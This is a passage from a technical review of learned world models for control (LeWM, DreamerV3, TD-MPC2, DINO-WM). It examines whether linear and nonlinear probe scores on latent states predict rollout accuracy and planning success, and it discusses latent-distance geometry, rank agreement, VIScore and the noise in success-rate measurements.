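| CartPole | true state | 900 | 20 to 50 |
| CartPole | pixels | 400 | 20 to 50 |
| Reacher | either | 950 | 1 |

With plans of ten steps or fewer, the planner did little better than random actions on Pendulum and CartPole. Swinging a pole up requires moving away from the goal first, and a short plan scored only by distance to the goal gets no credit for that. The value head normally supplies this credit, which is why the complete agent can succeed with three steps. With longer plans, the models trained on states matched the complete agent's reward, so the distance-based objective and the search method were good enough. The models trained on pixels levelled off far below that reward.

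Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider attribute the lower level to errors that accumulate in the rollouts. These errors probably explain much of it, but the probe that supplies the cost may also decode imagined states incorrectly. Planning again with a probe refitted on imagined states would help separate the two causes.

According to the study's abstract, none of the models solves its task by modelling the environment faithfully. That claim fits the pixel models on Pendulum and CartPole better than the models trained on states. On CartPole, LeWM trained on states had an LRC of 0.999 after 30 steps and scored 757 with a planner that relied entirely on its dynamics model.

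### Supplying the missing velocity

The probes showed that all three families recovered positions well from pixels but had trouble with velocities, which a single image does not show. To test whether this caused the poor rollouts, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider retrained the CartPole models with the true velocities of the cart and the pole as an additional encoder input. During a rollout, the model received no further velocities and had to predict how they changed. They also trained TD-MPC2 and LeWM on one image at a time instead of three. Each cell of the table gives LRC after ten steps, followed by the probe's velocity error.

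| Input | DreamerV3 | TD-MPC2 | LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0.952 / 2.3% | 0.974 / 1.2% | 1.000 / 0.7% |
| Usual images | 0.638 / 9.5% | 0.296 / 11.5% | 0.967 / 10.2% |
| Usual images and velocity | 0.379 / 8.1% | 0.808 / 1.9% | 0.996 / 1.3% |
| One image | not tested | 0.277 / 130.6% | 0.794 / 130.4% |
| One image and velocity | not tested | 0.795 / 1.8% | 0.993 / 1.3% |

Supplying velocity to TD-MPC2 raised LRC from 0.30 to 0.81 and cut the velocity error to about a sixth, which is good evidence that velocity was a large part of the problem. The intervention showed that the probe had found a real fault and that fixing it improved the rollouts, which a probe score alone could not have established.

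The extra input probably helped because training with velocities taught the model to store them in its latent and its dynamics model to update them from step to step, rather than because it supplied the pole's initial velocity. The rollouts begin at the start of an episode, when the cart and the pole are almost at rest, so the supplied velocity is always close to zero.

DreamerV3 did not benefit from the intervention. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider describe it as having no effect, but the model's LRC fell from 0.64 to 0.38. They suggest that the velocity reaches the encoded state but not the imagined one, which could create a mismatch. The velocity error fell only from 9.5% to 8.1%, so the model stored little of the new input in a form the probe could read. The experiment therefore shows little about whether DreamerV3's rollouts would improve if its latent contained accurate velocities.

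More accurate rollouts did not reliably lead to higher reward. Given one image and the true velocity, TD-MPC2 had an LRC of 0.05 after 30 steps and earned a reward of 865, while LeWM had an LRC of 0.94 and earned 195. Much of this difference must come from the controllers, because TD-MPC2 has a value head trained on the task and LeWM relies only on search. But LeWM trained on states earned 757 with the same kind of search. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider point out that swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over that horizon may not be enough to plan the whole movement.

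*Frozen in a Frame* (2026) reports worse results for velocity in LeWM. Zhang, Liu and colleagues fitted ridge probes to the released LeWM models for PushT, Reacher, Cube and TwoRoom. Position probes had an R² of 0.94 to 0.98, but velocity probes scored about zero, even with three successive latents as input. The paper also proves that a latent computed from one image without motion blur cannot contain more information about velocity than the positions in that image do, however large the encoder is.

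The proof explains why the linear probe failed with a single latent, but not why it failed with three. If position is linearly readable, a linear probe can estimate velocity by subtracting one position from the next. This may have failed because small errors in position become large errors in velocity. A position probe with an R² of 0.95 still has a typical error of 22% of the positions' standard deviation, and an object may move much less than that between two frames. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's nonlinear probe, which also used three latents, recovered velocity with an error of about 10%, though on CartPole and with models they had trained themselves.

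Zhang and colleagues also tested the dynamics model. They changed the PushT simulator so that objects keep moving after a push, and constructed pairs of situations with the same current image but opposite velocities. The two futures ended up more than 230 pixels apart in the simulator, but LeWM's rollouts separated them by less than 1% of the true distance. The released PushT environment damps motion as strongly as the simulator allows, so LeWM could learn little from it about coasting objects. DINO-WM failed in much the same way on Khan and Šiljak's slippery floor, and in both cases the training data may explain the failure more than the architecture does.

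### Mixing the state nonlinearly

Missing velocity did not explain the whole difference between pixels and true states. Pixels are also a complicated nonlinear function of the state. To isolate this difficulty, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider replaced the images with CartPole's five state variables, passed through a fixed, invertible network with up to three layers. They trained new models on the network's output, which keeps all the information in the original state.

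LeWM's LRC and reward both fell as the number of layers increased. It solved the task with the raw state and with one layer, but failed with two or three. The network applies its nonlinear function only between layers, so a single layer produces a linear mixture of the variables. LeWM therefore worked with a linear change of coordinates but failed when the change was nonlinear, although no information was missing.

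Probe errors differed very little between success and failure. LeWM solved the task with one layer, where its position error was about 0.5%, but failed with two layers, where the error was a little over 1.5%. It also failed with pixels, where the error was slightly above 1%. All of these scores are excellent by the usual standards of probing, and nobody could have chosen a threshold in advance that separated success from failure. The small rise in error is more likely a symptom of the failure than its cause.

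Later work suggests that the training method matters here. Schmidt and colleagues trained models on rollouts of many steps instead of one and had them predict the latent's rate of change. On a similar test with up to five layers, their models still solved CartPole, with rewards falling from about 850 to 700, while models trained on single steps stayed at 200 to 300. With pixel inputs, their models failed on CartPole, with rewards of 221 and 232, even though their LRC was about 0.9 or higher after one second.

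### Checks on the measure

LRC compares each model with its own latents, which differ in size and content between models. A model that stores many unpredictable details of the image could have a low LRC even if it predicted the physical state well. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore repeated the analysis in physical units, applying frozen nonlinear probes to the imagined states and comparing the results with the simulator. The two measures correlated at 0.81 across models, tasks and input types. The results for pixel models were less extreme in physical units, but the order of the models was the same. The main findings are therefore unlikely to be an artefact of the latent space, though the probes used for the physical measure may fail on imagined states.

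LRC was generally no higher on episodes from each model's own controller than on random episodes. But for LeWM trained on pixels in Reacher, it levelled off near 0.7 on the controller's episodes and collapsed within a few steps on random ones. The horizon and the training data can also affect LRC. Schmidt and colleagues trained LeWM on random episodes alone for Pendulum and CartPole, and report an average LRC of 0.0 after one second across the three tasks, compared with 0.97 after ten steps for CartPole in the table.

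The tasks are simple and deterministic. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the idea that good control implies an accurate model, and they don't claim that all world models fail this way. Their main decoding results come from nonlinear probes, so linear probes might do worse on the same latents.

LRC also follows only the recorded trajectory, so it does not directly test how predictions change when the state changes. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested this for TD-MPC2 on Pendulum. They passed the true state through a fixed random network, trained 35 models on the output, and compared the models' rollouts with a baseline that finds the most similar recorded state and replays what followed. After ten steps, the models did better than the baseline in six of seven settings. They then shifted the latent at the start of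 a rollout and compared the change in the prediction with the change in the simulator. The models with default settings had an error of 1.61 after ten steps and 2.09 after 25, where predicting no change gives an error of 1.

These errors suggest that a model can track typical trajectories better than a lookup table and still respond wrongly to a disturbance. The test was hard because the starting states had higher speeds than the training data. Francisco and colleagues also used a linear map to convert latents back into observations, so some of the error may come from the map.

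## Why models with equal probe scores plan differently

Suppose the true state is a position (x, y), the latent is (x, y/10) and the goal is the origin. A linear probe recovers the state exactly, because it can multiply the second entry by ten. A planner compares two plans, and the dynamics model predicts both endpoints perfectly.

| Plan | True endpoint | True distance to goal | Latent endpoint | Latent distance to goal |
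|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | (1, 0) | 1 |
| B | (0, 5) | 5 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

Plan A ends much closer to the goal, but a planner that minimises latent distance picks B.

The same can happen with any invertible linear encoding z = Ms + c. A probe can undo M, but the planner's cost depends on it:

‖z − z_goal‖² = (s − s_goal)ᵀ MᵀM (s − s_goal)

In the example, the cost gives squared error in y one hundredth the weight of squared error in x. The cost is guaranteed to rank endpoints correctly only if M rotates or reflects the state and scales all directions equally, as in the theorem of Klindt and colleagues.

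The distortion matters when no candidate plan reaches the goal, because the planner then has to choose which error to leave, and M affects that choice. A plan that ends exactly at the goal has a latent distance of zero whatever M is, so it beats every other candidate.

### How training can rescale the state

LeWM's regulariser, SIGReg, pushes the latents toward equal variance in every direction. If y varies ten times as much as x in the training data, a linear encoder can meet that target by dividing y by ten, which gives the latent in the example. *Anisotropic Representations Improve Planning in JEPA World Models* (Kang, Oh and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for linear worlds with Gaussian variables and little noise, where training with SIGReg makes MᵀM approach a multiple of Σ⁻¹ (Σ is the covariance of the state). Errors in variables that varied little during training therefore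 count most.

They also trained a nonlinear encoder on a small simulated system. When they reduced the noise 30-fold, prediction error fell, but the normalised gap between the chosen plan and the best one stayed near 0.16 across ten training seeds. They deliberately put the goals out of reach, so the test shows the effect is real but not how much it matters on ordinary tasks.

A latent also has many more entries than a task has variables, and latent distance adds up the differences in all of them. *Representation Geometry Matters for Planning with JEPA World Models* (Hu, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) proves that a probe can recover the state perfectly even when latent distance is almost uncorrelated with distance between states. In the paper's construction, k of the latent's d entries hold the state and the rest vary independently of it. If all entries have equal variance, the paper's formula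 gives a correlation of √(k/d) between squared latent distance and squared state distance. For a two-dimensional position in LeWM's 192 entries, the correlation is 0.10.

### Changing only the planner's cost

The most direct evidence comes from TwoRoom, where the agent has to pass through a door. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* tested three trained LeWM models. A linear probe predicted position from their latents with an R² of 0.998. The paper kept each model and the search method fixed and changed only the cost function.

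| Cost | Goals reached |
|---|---|
| Latent distance | 1.7% |
| Distance between positions decoded by the probe | 94.2% |
| Latent distance along the directions the probe uses | 90.8% |
| Latent distance along all other directions | 1.7% |

The directions the probe uses contributed only 0.5% to 0.7% of the squared latent distance. A larger search with the original cost reached only 2.5% of the goals. Since the dynamics model was the same throughout, its errors cannot explain the difference between 1.7% and 94.2%.

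Singh found much the same with a separately trained LeWM checkpoint and goals 100 frames away. Using decoded positions raised the success rate on 50 goals from 26% to 88%. Latent distance stopped rising at a true distance of about 80 units and decreased slightly after about 120, so moving away from a distant goal could lower the cost. The encoding is probably nonlinear, because with a linear encoding, latent distance would grow in proportion to true distance along any straight line.

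### Readable information and plan ranking on PushT

Wang and colleagues distinguish two properties of a latent. It has *information sufficiency* if probes can predict task-relevant quantities from it with small error. It has *decision-metric alignment* if, for any two plans, the one with the lower latent cost also has the lower real cost.

They measure the second property as follows.

1. They take a start and a goal from a held-out demonstration.
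2. They draw 64 random action sequences from the planner's initial distribution.
3. The world model rolls out each sequence, which gives its latent distance to the goal.
4. The simulator runs the same sequences, which gives their real distances to the goal.
5. They compute the Spearman rank correlation between the two lists, which is 1 if the orders match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.
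6. They repeat this for 30 start-goal pairs and average the results.

They applied this measure of rank agreement, called Plan-Real Spearman, to five variants of LeWM trained on PushT for one epoch. "Inverse-only" adds a head that predicts the action from two successive latents. DA-LeWM has this head and another that predicts the demonstrator's action from the current latent and the goal latent. "All-heads" has both, plus reward and value heads trained on the faulty labels described earlier. The planner uses none of the heads, so they can help only by changing the latents and the dynamics during training.

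| Variant | State R² | Rank agreement | Planning success |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 0.90 | 0.280 | 49.3% |
| Inverse-only | 0.89 | 0.420 | 64.0% |
| All-heads | 0.89 | 0.410 | 71.3% |
| DA-LeWM | 0.90 | 0.412 | 92.7% |
| LeWM without SIGReg | −6.14 | 0.031 | 2.0% |

The four working variants have almost the same state R², and their scores on probes for the action and the goal action differ by at most 0.03, but their planning success ranges from 49.3% to 92.7%. The collapsed variant fails at both probing and planning, so the probes can detect a broken latent even though they don't separate the working variants.

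Each row comes from a single training run, and another run of the same variant might have scored quite differently. Chance in the evaluation cannot explain a gap of 43 points, because the success rates are averages over 150 episodes. The state R² is a single figure for the whole state, so it could hide a difference in, say, the block's angle.

Rank agreement may have risen from 0.280 to 0.420 because the head can predict an action from two latents only if the change between them depends on the action. The rank correlation between the size of that change and the size of the action was −0.03 in LeWM, 0.38 in the inverse-only variant and 0.43 in DA-LeWM. *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* (2026) supports this explanation with a better control on another task. Over 30 scenes, rank agreement was −0.02 for the plain model and 0.88 when the encoder's latents had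 to predict the action, but 0.00 when the actions were shuffled.

On Reacher, the extra heads hardly changed rank agreement (0.504 to 0.523) or success (82% to 84%). On the cube task, rank agreement is unreliable because most random plans never touch the cube. In some sets, 63 of the 64 plans had the same real cost.

### When two plans keep their order

Wang and colleagues also derive a condition that guarantees latent distance ranks two plans correctly. Let c be the real distance from a plan's endpoint to the goal, and ĉ the latent distance the planner calculates. They make two assumptions about the plans.

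1. Rollout error is limited. The imagined endpoint lies within ε of the encoded state of the real endpoint, so ‖ẑ_H − z_H‖ ≤ ε.
2. Encoder distortion is limited. For constants 0 < μ ≤ L, any two relevant states satisfy μ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ‖z − z′‖ ≤ L‖s − s′‖.

By the second assumption, the encoded endpoint lies between μc and Lc from the encoded goal. Replacing it with the imagined endpoint changes that distance by at most ε, by the triangle inequality. Therefore

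μc − ε ≤ ĉ ≤ Lc + ε

Now suppose plan 1 is really better than plan 2. The latent costs must have the same order if the highest possible value of ĉ₁ is below the lowest possible value of ĉ₂:

Lc₁ + ε < μc₂ − ε, which is the same as μc₂ > Lc₁ + 2ε

In the opening example, L is 1, μ is 0.1 and ε is 0. The order is guaranteed only if one plan ends more than ten times as far from the goal as the other, but B ends only five times as far away as A. A linear probe on encoded states measures neither the ratio L/μ nor ε, so its score gives little evidence of whether the condition holds.

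The condition is also hard to meet in practice. Wang and colleagues tested an approximate version on random PushT plans, and only 22% to 33% of pairs satisfied it, depending on the variant. At those rates, the minimum rank correlation guaranteed by the theory is negative, although the measured correlations were positive. The share of pairs that met the condition correlated at 0.895 with rank agreement, but both are calculated from the same two lists of costs, which accounts for part of that correlation.

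### What rank agreement leaves unexplained

The inverse-only variant and DA-LeWM have nearly equal rank agreement on random plans, 0.420 and 0.412, but their success rates are 64.0% and 92.7%. The ranking of random plans therefore cannot fully explain the difference in success. A planner ranks random plans only in its first round, so Wang and colleagues repeated the measurement during the search, using 15 start-goal pairs.

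| Stage of the search | LeWM | Inverse-only | All-heads | DA-LeWM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.403 | 0.523 | 0.515 | 0.536 |
| Middle round | 0.227 | 0.261 | 0.249 | 0.253 |
| Final elites | 0.036 | −0.089 | −0.010 | −0.011 |

In the later rounds, rank agreement falls in every variant as the candidates become more alike. The differences from LeWM are no longer statistically clear, so these rounds do not explain the gap either.

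The correlation among the elites can be near zero even when the search has ended in a good place, since 30 plans that all reach the goal would also be hard to rank. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) ran the final candidates of two released planners in the simulator. One of the planners used JEPA-WM, a world model with the same frozen image encoder as DINO-WM. After a full search on PushT, its top-scored candidate succeeded in 66.7% of episodes, and a random final candidate succeeded at the same rate. At least one final candidate succeeded in only 68.8% of episodes. The result therefore depended almost entirely on where the search ended, which a rank correlation among the final candidates does not measure.

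The real cost in Wang and colleagues' measure may also hide a difference between the models. It is the plain distance over seven numbers: the positions of the agent and the block, the agent's velocity and the block's angle in radians. Success requires the block to be within 20° of its target angle and the positions to be within 20 units of theirs, but an error of 20° counts as only 0.35 units in the distance. The angle therefore has almost no effect on the measure, and DA-LeWM could rank angles much better than the inverse-only variant without scoring higher. Nobody has tested this, but repeating the measurement with a cost based on the success test would be easy.

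Luck in training could also explain the difference in planning. Wang and colleagues trained a second DA-LeWM from a different random start, but checked only its rank agreement (0.436), not its planning. Their test of different weights on the goal-action loss is some evidence against luck, because models with similar weights had similar success rates. Success was 64.0% with a weight of zero (the inverse-only variant) and 63.3% with 0.03, compared with 92.7% with 0.1 and 89.3% with 0.3.

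Much of DA-LeWM's advantage may be in learning speed, since the 43-point gap on PushT was measured early in training. In a longer comparison, again with one training run per method and task, DA-LeWM stayed ahead of LeWM on all four tasks over ten epochs. But its final success rate on PushT was only 2.7 points above the published figure for LeWM (98.7% against 96%). The same comparison gives 87.3% against 86% on Reacher, 80.7% against 74% on Cube, and 96% against 87% on TwoRoom.

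### Other tests of the geometric explanation

Hu and colleagues tested more directly whether making the state readable is enough. They trained two versions of LeWM with the same state labels, one to decode the state from the latent and the other to make distances between latents correlate with distances between states. The table shows each version's change in success rate relative to LeWM, in percentage points, averaged over two training runs and five search budgets.

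| Task | Trained to decode the state | Trained to match distances |
|---|---|---|
| PushT | +5.2 | +4.4 |
| Reacher | +1.2 | +2.6 |
| Cube | +4.1 | +6.5 |
| TwoRoom | +0.8 | +10.2 |
| PointMaze | −2.2 | +2.5 |

Matching distances worked better on four of the five tasks, but the difference was large only on TwoRoom. This supports the geometric explanation, although training on readable information helped on PushT and Cube.

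Latent distances that track state distances do not guarantee better planning. On PushT, the rank correlation between the two distances was 0.70 for DINO-WM and 0.13 for LeWM, but LeWM planned successfully 63.9% of the time, compared with 51.7% for DINO-WM. DINO-WM's rollout error, relative to the spread of its latents, was eight times as large as LeWM's.

The correlation over all pairs of states may also be the wrong thing to measure. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models*, trained each of their models with six seeds and found that planning success in mazes and on Reacher tracked the smoothness of latent paths rather than this correlation. They measured smoothness by encoding a smooth movement and comparing the length of its latent path before and after averaging neighbouring points. On all three tasks, the three methods with the most jagged paths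 were the weakest planners. This makes sense for a planner that replans often and compares distances over only a few steps. On tasks with objects, readable information mattered too, and the two best planners on PushT kept the block's position readable.

### Failures that are not due to the distance

Latent distance often works well when a good plan is among the candidates. *IMWM* (2026) replaced LeWM's dynamics with the true simulator and kept the latent distance. When at least one of the 300 candidates reached the goal, the planner ranked a successful one first 95.6% of the time on Cube and 99.6% on TwoRoom. The opening example suggests this result, since a plan that reaches the goal has a latent distance near zero however the latent is scaled.

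Zhang and Li measured how much worse the top-scored candidate was than the best one, on a scale where the best choice gets 0 and a random choice gets 1. They then scored the same candidates using the encodings of their real outcomes, which removes prediction error. The results for JEPA-WM with a small search were as follows.

| Task | Episodes with a successful candidate | Score with predictions | Score with real outcomes |
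|---|---|---|---|
| PointMaze | 90.3% | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| Wall | 36.1% | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| PushT | 26.4% | 0.58 | 0.53 |

In tasks where most episodes included a successful candidate, choosing by latent distance worked nearly perfectly once the predictions were correct. Perfect predictions helped much less in tasks where few episodes included one and the planner usually had to choose among unsuccessful candidates. The three tasks also differ in many other ways, but DINO-WM shows the same pattern.

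Prediction errors can still be the larger problem. In *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?*, Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) ran 128 final candidates per starting state in the simulator. In 28% to 94% of states, depending on the model and task, the planner chose badly because of its predictions but would have chosen well by applying latent distance to the real outcomes. In at most 20% of states, it would have chosen badly by latent distance even with the real outcomes.

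The search can also miss a good plan that has a lower cost than the plans it finds. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Scoring?*, examined 20 failures of DINO-WM on PushT for which they knew a successful plan. In 17 of them, that plan had a lower latent cost than all 900 recorded candidates. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) changed only how the planner samples actions, and success rose in all nine combinations of model and task. Two models with equal probe scores and equally good costs can therefore differ in success if the search finds good plans more often with one than with the other.

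### Planners with a learned score

The rescaling argument applies to planners that use raw latent distance, such as those in LeWM and DINO-WM. TD-MPC2 scores plans with reward and value heads, and DreamerV3 trains a policy on the latent. The heads and the policy have their own weights, so they can undo a rescaling as a probe does. In the opening example, a value head could learn to multiply the second entry by ten. Planning can still fail if the head is inaccurate on the imagined states it scores.

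A learned planning cost can also work better than true distance. *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Models* trained a small network on LeWM's frozen latents to predict how many steps separate two states in a recording, and used its output as the cost. Success on the TwoRoom test rose from 1.7% to 97.5%. Singh used the same idea and reached 98% of goals, compared with 88% for decoded positions. Straight-line distance ignores the wall, but for pairs of states equally far apart, Singh's network gave a 24% higher cost when the wall stood between them.

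Such a score depends on its training data. In the first study, success fell to 36.7% when the network learned only from states at most 50 steps apart, and to zero in a separate test where few recordings passed through the door. The LeWM checkpoint released by Maes and colleagues imagines states less accurately. Planning with it reached 34% of goals using Singh's learned cost and 70% using decoded positions. Zhang and Li trained two scorers, for PointMaze and PushT. Both ranked a fixed set of candidates better than latent distance did, but neither raised planning success.

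## How well probe scores predict performance across models

Models with the same probe score can differ greatly in how well they plan, but probes could still be a useful guide if higher-scoring models do better on average. Comparing models by probe score would then save a lot of computing, since fitting a probe takes minutes and training an agent takes hours or days. Researchers first measured the correlation between probe scores and performance in agents without a world model, and later in world models used for planning.

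### Agents without a world model

In *Light-weight probing of unsupervised representations for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, GX-Chen and colleagues (2022) proposed linear probes as a faster substitute for training agents on Atari games. They pretrained encoders on recorded play in nine ways, froze them and fitted two linear classifiers to each. The reward probe predicts whether a reward occurs in the current state, and the action probe predicts which action an expert would take there. They then trained Rainbow, a Q-learning agent, on top of each frozen encoder. A reward probe took 10 minutes to fit, while each run of the agent took 8 to 12 hours.

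Across the nine encoders, the reward probe's published scores predicted agent performance well, with a rank correlation of about 0.93 with the agents' average score, calculated without the extreme runs. For the action probe, the paper reports correlations of 0.39 with the same average and 0.57 with the median over games. These figures are approximate, since recalculating the 0.39 from the published scores gives 0.53.

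Lee, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *On the Importance of Feature Decorrelation for Unsupervised Representation Learning*, repeated the comparison on 26 games with a different set of pretraining methods. This time the action probe predicted performance better, with a rank correlation of 0.73 against 0.56 for the reward probe. They concluded that a higher probe score may not guarantee better performance. Two of their encoders had almost the same action score (25.8 and 25.9) and similar reward scores (65.6 and 67.7), but the agents reached 35% and 45% of the way from random to human play. They also used probe scores to choose the learning rate for each competing method, so a misleading score could have given a method a poor learning rate.

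de Oliveira, Martins and colleagues (2025), in *Sliding Puzzles Gym*, tested agents on the 8-tile sliding puzzle, with tiles cut from photographs. Each training run draws its photographs from a pool of fixed size, and a larger pool makes the images more varied without changing the puzzle. After training, a linear classifier predicted the arrangement of the tiles from the frozen encoder. Its accuracy had a correlation of −0.81 with the number of steps an agent needed to reach 80% success, so agents with more readable encoders learned faster.

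Part of that correlation comes from pool size, because more photographs make the arrangement harder to read and the puzzle harder to learn. At a fixed pool size, the published averages for 11 kinds of agent give rank correlations of about −0.65 with one photograph, −0.35 with five and −0.90 with ten.

With ten photographs, four kinds of agent never reached 80% success in the 10 million steps allowed, and they had the four lowest probe accuracies, between 65% and 82%. Probe accuracy predicted the other agents' learning speed less well. Agents with accuracies between 88% and 90% needed from 0.8 to 9.7 million steps to reach 80% success. With one photograph, every accuracy was above 99.5%, but the steps needed ranged from 0.24 to 2.09 million. It is also unclear whether better representations improve performance or the reverse, since an agent that solves the puzzle sees more of the states that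 its encoder has to represent.

None of the agents in these correlations used a world model to choose actions or to train. Some of the Atari encoders were trained alongside a dynamics model, but the agents used only the encoder. De Oliveira and colleagues also trained DreamerV3 on the puzzles but did not probe it. These results support the idea that an agent learns a policy more easily when a probe can read the state from its representation, but they don't show whether this also helps a world model imagine futures.

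### Probe scores and planning success

Wu, Balestriero and Levine (2026) made this comparison in *VIScore* for world models that plan by search. They saved a checkpoint after every training epoch of LeWM and of a variant with a different regulariser, then tested how well several measures ranked the checkpoints by planning success. They also proposed their own measure, VIScore. They chose its constants on 14 training runs and tested it on 103 checkpoints from 33 other runs.

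The table shows rank correlations with planning success. "Pooled" combines the checkpoints from PushT, Reacher and TwoRoom. The last two columns cover 23 checkpoints from four other methods and 20 checkpoints from a maze task. Empowerment measures how many distinguishable futures the agent's actions can produce in the model.

| Measure | PushT | Reacher | TwoRoom | Pooled | Other methods | Maze |
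|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State probe (R²) | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.32 | 0.75 |
| Empowerment | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.87 |
| VIScore | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.87 |

The state probe predicts planning performance, but less well than VIScore in every column. Even if the 23 checkpoints were independent, a measured correlation of 0.32 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.1 to 0.65.

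Probe scores also did not reliably predict success rates on a new task. Wu and colleagues fitted a rising curve from probe score to success rate on two tasks, then used it to predict success on the third. The predictions for the held-out runs were off by 27.6 percentage points on average, compared with 18.2 points for simply guessing the median success rate of the other two tasks. The same R², such as 0.95, can evidently go with different success rates on different tasks, which is unsurprising because tasks differ in how precisely the agent has to act.

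The correlation also varied with the planner. In another test, Wu and colleagues ran six planners on the same 36 checkpoints. The probe scores were therefore the same, but on PushT their correlation with success ranged from 0.25 to 0.77. With so few checkpoints per task, much of that range may be chance.

### The three parts of VIScore

VIScore is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which its authors call veracity, influence and sobriety.

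*Veracity* measures whether rollouts are accurate enough for the task:

veracity = erf( d_tol / (2√2 · σ_roll) )

Here σ_roll is the typical distance between the imagined and encoded states after a five-step rollout, and d_tol is the latent distance that corresponds to the task's tolerance for success, such as 20 pixels on PushT. The error function, erf, turns their ratio into a number between 0 and 1. Veracity is 0.38 when σ_roll equals d_tol, 0.68 when it is half of d_tol, and 0.95 when it is a quarter of d_tol. Doubling all latents doesn't change veracity, because both distances double.

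*Influence* is empowerment with a cap:

influence = min(m / 82, 1),  m = ½ log det(I + E⁻¹S)

S is the covariance of the imagined endpoints when the actions vary, and E is the covariance of the prediction error over the same number of steps. m is large when different actions lead to endpoints that differ by more than the model's error. The cap reflects the finding that extra empowerment is only weakly related to success once a model has enough.

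*Sobriety* tests whether a search can exploit the model's errors. For each of 64 recorded expert actions, the test sets the goal to the state that the action reached. A small search then looks for other actions that the model predicts will end closer to that goal than the expert's action. With a perfect model, the expert's action has a latent distance of zero, so no other action can beat it. Sobriety is the share of cases in which the search finds no improvement.

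All three parts involve the dynamics model, which a probe on encoded states leaves out. Veracity alone had a pooled correlation of 0.81 on the held-out runs and 0.62 on the other methods, against 0.61 and 0.32 for the state probe. The accuracy of imagined states, measured against what the task requires, therefore predicted planning performance better than how well a probe could read encoded states. Within a task, empowerment predicted performance about as well as the full VIScore. VIScore's main advantage is that its values are roughly comparable across tasks. It also takes only about seven seconds per checkpoint to compute, while running 50 planning episodes takes at least 20 times as long.

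VIScore failed to predict success on the task in which a robot arm moves a cube. Its correlation with success was −0.29, and the state probe's was −0.05. Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to the grip. An episode succeeds only if the gripper closes on the cube, an all-or-nothing event that none of VIScore's three parts measures. Influence was also at its cap for every checkpoint, so it could not distinguish them.

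The explanation is plausible, but the data only weakly support it. Success on the cube task varied between checkpoints by no more than the error of a single measurement, so even an ideal score would have had little variation to predict. Wu and colleagues exclude the task from the pooled results for this reason, so the 0.91 describes only tasks without grasping.

### Broken models and working ones

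The correlations in these studies depend heavily on which models are compared. A pool with checkpoints from every epoch includes half-trained models, which tend to do poorly on both the probe and planning. The maze pool's 20 checkpoints come from only two training runs, so its correlation of 0.75 may largely reflect training progress. The probe's correlation was lowest in the pool of other methods, which has one checkpoint per training run and probably few half-trained models.

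A narrower range of models lowers a correlation even if the underlying relation stays the same. Suppose probe score and success have a correlation of r in a broad pool, and a narrower pool has the same straight-line relation and the same scatter around it, but a spread of probe scores only k times as wide. Its correlation is

r′ = kr / √(1 − r² + k²r²)

With r = 0.8 and k = 0.3, r′ is 0.37. A probe that separates broken models from working ones can thus rank the working ones poorly even if readability matters just as much among them. The ranking may also fail because the working models differ in something the probe doesn't measure, as with the four working PushT variants, which had nearly equal state R².

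*Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves* reports a case where poor probe results matched poor performance. In its benchmark, SLIM, a small disc called the pusher has to push several small objects into coloured zones. Ordinary LeWM succeeded in 3 of 1,200 trials. The probe, a small neural network, predicted the pusher's position from the latent with an error of 163 pixels in a frame 512 pixels wide, about the same as always guessing the average position. The likely reason is that random actions change only 0.37% of the image per step, so an encoder that leaves out the pusher and the objects adds little prediction error.

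Training the encoder so that the agent's action could be identified from the latents reduced the probe's position error to 8.5 pixels and raised success to 34.8%, so the probe's earlier, larger error had reflected a real fault in the encoder.

The study's proposed test for new models is a different measure, action sensitivity, which needs no position labels. It passes 32 random actions through the dynamics model from the same latent and calculates

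sensitivity = variance of the predicted latents / mean squared distance from the current latent

The measure is 0 if the model predicts the same future for every action. Among 28 trained configurations, every one that scored below about 0.05 failed at planning. Above that value, success ranged from 1% to 83%. The paper therefore uses the measure to rule models out, but not to rank the ones that remain.

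In two comparisons, sensitivity above the threshold predicted success poorly. Ordinary LeWM had a sensitivity of 0.88 in two versions of SLIM with livelier physics, but it succeeded in 10% of trials in one and 53% in the other. On standard SLIM, raising the weight of the action loss from 0.3 to 1 lowered sensitivity from 0.80 to 0.54 but raised success from 29% to 37%.

A position probe can reveal problems that the action-sensitivity threshold does not. With a larger encoder and the same action loss, sensitivity was 0.53, well above the threshold, but success was only 3.3%. The probe's error on object positions had risen from 15 to 72 pixels. The larger model may have needed more training.

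Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with feature rank, the number of directions in which an encoder's features vary noticeably. Agents performed poorly on every Atari game where the rank was 300 or less, and had mixed results on games where it was higher.

### How good a measure planning success is

A weak correlation can also come from the measure of performance. Many papers report success over 50 episodes. If the true success rate is p, the standard deviation of the measured rate is

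√(p(1 − p) / 50)

which is 6.1 percentage points for p = 0.75 and 5.7 for p = 0.8. For the difference between two models tested on separate episodes, it is above 8 points.

This noise limits how strongly any score can correlate with measured success rates. If the true success rates of a group of models have a standard deviation of 6 points and measurement adds noise of the same size, even a score that matched the true rates exactly would correlate with the measured ones at only √(36/72) ≈ 0.71. With 150 episodes per model, the limit rises to about 0.87.

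The choice of goals has already produced misleading rankings. On the evaluation seed that most papers use, Wu and colleagues' variant of LeWM had a 98% success rate on PushT, compared with 96% for LeWM. With three fresh seeds, the rates were 92% and 91%. For goals 50 steps away, the same LeWM models' success rate fell from 57% to 44% with the fresh seeds.

Noise in the measured success rates does not explain the probe's weak result on PushT, however. VIScore was compared with the same rates and scored 0.84, while the probe scored 0.38.

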